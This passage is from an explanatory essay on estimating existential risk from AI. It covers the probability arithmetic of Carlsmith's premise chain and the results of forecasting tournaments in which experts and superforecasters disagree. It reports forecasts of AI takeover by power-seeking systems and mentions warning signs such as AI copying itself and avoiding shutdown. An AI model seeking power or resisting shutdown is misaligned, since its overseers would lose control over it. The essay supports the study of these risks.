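People may also be unsure what probability to give a premise. Suppose premises 3 and 5 are each equally likely to deserve a probability of 10 percent or 70 percent, independently of each other. Both still average 40 percent. With the other four premises at their 2021 values, there are three possible totals:

| Premises 3 and 5 | Chance of this case | Total risk |
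|---|---|---|
| Both 10% | 1 in 4 | 0.3% |
| One 10%, the other 70% | 1 in 2 | 2.2% |
| Both 70% | 1 in 4 | 15.7% |

The mean is 5.1 percent, the same as before, but the median is only 2.2 percent. The total is below the mean three times out of four. A single low factor makes the product small, and high factors can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100 percent.

If a thousand civilisations in our position were divided among the three cases in these proportions, about 51 would suffer the catastrophe, including 39 of the 250 in the most dangerous case. A civilisation that doesn't know which case it is in therefore faces a risk of 5.1 percent. The expected loss is this figure multiplied by the size of the loss, so the low median doesn't show that the risk from AI is smaller than experts think.

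The median, or some other point in the distribution, is the right measure for some other questions. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord considered whether humanity is alone in the galaxy, which also involves multiplying several very uncertain numbers. A 1 percent chance of a million other civilisations and a 99 percent chance of none would give an average of 10,000, yet we would almost certainly be alone. They wanted to know the probability that there were no others, which can't be read from the average. With AI, the average over the possible values of the risk is itself the probability of catastrophe.

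Uncertainty can raise the median risk as well as lower it. Suppose survival requires two safeguards to work, and each is equally likely to have a 30 percent or a 90 percent chance of working. The mean chance of survival is 36 percent and the median is 27 percent, so the median risk of disaster, 73 percent, is higher than the mean of 64 percent. Whether uncertainty makes the median risk look reassuring or alarming therefore depends on whether the analyst listed the conditions for catastrophe or for survival.

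The spread is still worth knowing because it shows how valuable research could be. In the three-case example, a study that revealed the true case could cut the estimate to 0.3 percent or raise it to 15.7 percent, and those two results would justify very different policies.

### What happens when premises rise and fall together?

The three-case example treated the two uncertain premises as independent, but the same facts often affect several premises at once. If alignment is harder than people expect, safe systems will be hard to build, deployed systems will do more damage, and people will struggle to correct them.

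Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one hard and one easy, and their figures for premises 3, 4 and 5 average to those in the 2021 estimate.

| | Hard world | Easy world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Premise 4 | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Premise 5 | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Total risk | 14.2% | 1.0% | 7.6% |

Multiplying the average figures gives 5.1 percent, but the true average risk is 7.6 percent. The product is too low because it uses each premise's original average, while the multiplication rule requires the premise's probability given that the earlier ones are true. If premise 3 is true, the hard world is 75 percent likely, so premise 4 should have a probability of 72.5 percent, not 65. If premise 4 is also true, the probability of premise 5 rises to 53 percent.

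Carlsmith's method allows for this, but he warned that people may struggle to imagine how much they would learn if the earlier premises proved true, and so may treat the premises as less connected than they are.

Links between premises can also reduce the risk. A trillion dollars of damage, as in premise 4, might frighten governments into controlling AI, which would make premise 5 less likely. If this response cut premise 5 from 40 to 25 percent, the total would fall to 3.2 percent. An analyst therefore has to work out why two premises are connected before deciding whether the estimate is too high or too low.

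Combining the opinions of several people can hide these links. One method is to pick one person's answer at random for each premise, multiply the six answers, and repeat thousands of times. Suppose there are only two people, a pessimist who gives every premise 90 percent, for a product of 53 percent, and an optimist who gives every premise 20 percent, for a product of 0.006 percent. If each is equally likely to be right, the risk is about 27 percent. But if we mix their answers premise by premise, the mean is 2.8 percent and the median is 0.6 percent.

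Nearly all mixed chains represent a view neither person holds. The method makes sense if people's errors on different premises are unrelated, but it is misleading if people are consistently optimistic or pessimistic across premises because they have different ideas about how AI works.

### What if the structure is wrong?

These calculations change the numbers but keep the same six steps. A chain of steps can also leave out something important, and more careful numbers won't reveal the omission.

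Carlsmith's chain ignores other routes to existential catastrophe. He calls his estimate a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive. He also leaves out people who use AI to gain power for themselves, and failures that don't involve power-seeking. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

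1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

where each p is the probability of one route. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI takeover has a probability of 5.1 percent, gradual disempowerment 3 percent, a permanent seizure of power by a small group 2 percent, and a biological attack 0.5 percent. The total is 10.3 percent, twice the figure for takeover alone.

Adding routes also means that the premises no longer all have the same proportional effect on the total. Halving premise 3 halves the chance of a takeover but reduces the total only from 10.3 to 7.8 percent, because the other routes remain. Every route requires irreversibility, so halving the probability that the harm becomes permanent on each route would reduce the total to 5.2 percent. A measure that improves recovery in general can therefore reduce the total more than one that reduces the chance of a takeover by the same proportion.

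The chain also leaves out timing. Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a 9 percent chance that researchers find a lasting solution. Catastrophe then comes first in about 10 percent of cases. If slower AI development halves the yearly danger without slowing safety research, that share falls to about 5 percent. If it halves both rates, the share stays at about 10 percent, and whichever outcome comes first is likely to come later. A chain that includes only the probability of each event happening by 2070 can't distinguish these two kinds of slowdown.

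A broader approach combines the chain's estimate with others that don't depend on its steps, such as those based on how often past predictions of disaster came true or on what happened to other species when humans arrived. The analyst then has to decide how much weight to give each one. If the chain gets three quarters of the weight and another model gets the rest, the combined estimate is 11.4 percent when the other model's estimate is 30 percent, and 3.9 percent when it is 0.1 percent.

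A second model with a quarter of the weight can more than double the estimate but can't reduce it by more than a quarter. The same asymmetry appeared when Weitzman averaged fat-tailed and thin-tailed models of the climate.

### Do long chains make everything look improbable?

People are often reluctant to call anything 99 percent likely, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to make its conclusion seem less probable. Twenty premises at 90 percent each, which may sound generous, multiply to 12 percent, while twenty at 99 percent multiply to 82 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith accepts that it could affect his own estimate.

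He tried to check for this bias by reducing the argument to three premises. He assigned a 65 percent probability to the premise that people will be able to build the systems, 35 percent to the premise that safe versions will be much harder to build, and 20 percent to the premise that the unsafe ones will cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5 percent. He also restated both versions as arguments that humanity would be fine, and estimated the probability of that at about 95 percent. But he had already grown used to the six premises and tried to keep all the versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the original estimate was free of bias.

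He replies that short arguments can mislead people too. Some events require many things to happen, which people can overlook when they answer a single question such as "Will AI permanently disempower humanity?" Someone who answers 20 percent may never have considered whether people could recover.

Splitting an argument into more steps doesn't in itself lower a correct estimate. If the earlier premises guarantee a later one, that premise has a probability of 100 percent and leaves the product unchanged. So it makes sense to estimate the risk with a few broad premises and again with many narrow ones, and to investigate any large difference. If the detailed version gives a much lower answer, the estimator may have set high probabilities too low, or an obstacle may be missing from the short version.

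### Where do real forecasters disagree?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 paid 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on different dangers to make forecasts and to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent, and that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

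The Forecasting Research Institute compares superforecasters with AI experts on the risk from AI. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives the chance that an AI catastrophe, if it happens, ends in extinction: about 18 percent for the superforecasters and 25 percent for the experts. This is a rough calculation, because the ratio of two medians doesn't necessarily match what a typical forecaster believes. Still, it suggests that the groups disagree mostly about whether a catastrophe will happen, and much less about whether it would then kill everyone. The figures don't cover permanent disempowerment, where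 the groups might disagree more about recovery.

In April and May 2023, a smaller project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to look for the reasons behind the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that after eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics.

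The two groups agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about four other matters:

- how long it would take for AI to far exceed people in every relevant field;
- how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction;
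- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for a very advanced AI;
- how well society would respond.

This largely matches the ranges in the earlier table, where premises 3 and 5 mattered most and premise 1 mattered little. It also shows how moderate disagreements can multiply into a large gap. The worried group's estimate is about 170 times the sceptics', but if three premises accounted equally for that gap, the groups would differ by a factor of only about 5.5 on each, such as 90 percent versus 16 percent.

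Timing explains much of the gap. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40 and 30 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Humanity could recover from some of those outcomes, so the similar figures don't mean that the groups agree about long-run existential risk.

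The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. The sceptics also started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear dangers too, which suggests that part of the disagreement has little to do with AI.

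A different method gives a similar picture. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast and then compared optimistic and pessimistic ones in pairs. The software looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled the others. In the debate about existential risk, they divide as follows:

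| Type of root disagreement | Average share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |
| Definitions | About 4% |

Koçak and colleagues also list 143 causal mechanisms that speakers used to support their conclusions, of which 70 come from the debate over existential risk and the rest from debates over jobs and human relationships. The most common pessimistic mechanism is that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals with no place for people. Optimists more often argue that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, or that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals.

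One comparison is between the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who is optimistic, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about capability growth (whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up) and irreversibility (whether well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable).

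Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the same speaker can appear in many pairs. Speakers also leave out many of their values, which the software has to infer. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content, but the software may still have misclassified some disagreements. The 2023 project, where people could question one another directly, also found that predictions and causes mattered more than morals, which makes the result more convincing.

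### Has new evidence changed anyone's mind?

Debate changed people's estimates very little. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, despite the payments. In the 2023 project, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussion. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor communication doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

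The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their views. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer to one leading question should close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point. The sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, while the worried group cared most about progress in alignment, so evidence that moved one group might not move the other.

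AI has since advanced faster than either group of tournament forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave the results AI achieved on four tests an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts gave them 24.6 percent. In 2022 the superforecasters saw a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

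This counts against slow forecasts of AI progress, but it doesn't show that the people most worried about extinction were right. Across the 38 settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with beliefs about existential risk. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and removing carbon dioxide from the air.

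More recent surveys do show some movement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with answers from April and May 2026. It uses a ten-level scale of technological importance, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the groups narrowed by about half.

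But the scale measures importance, not danger. In the same survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. A forecaster can raise the probability of premise 1, or expect faster capability growth, without changing their view of whether AI will seek power or whether people could recover from losing power.

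The wording of a question can also change an estimate more than the evidence does. In a public survey linked to the 2022 tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. A member of the research team thought the effect would probably be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such risks or about probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could exceed any change that months of argument produced.
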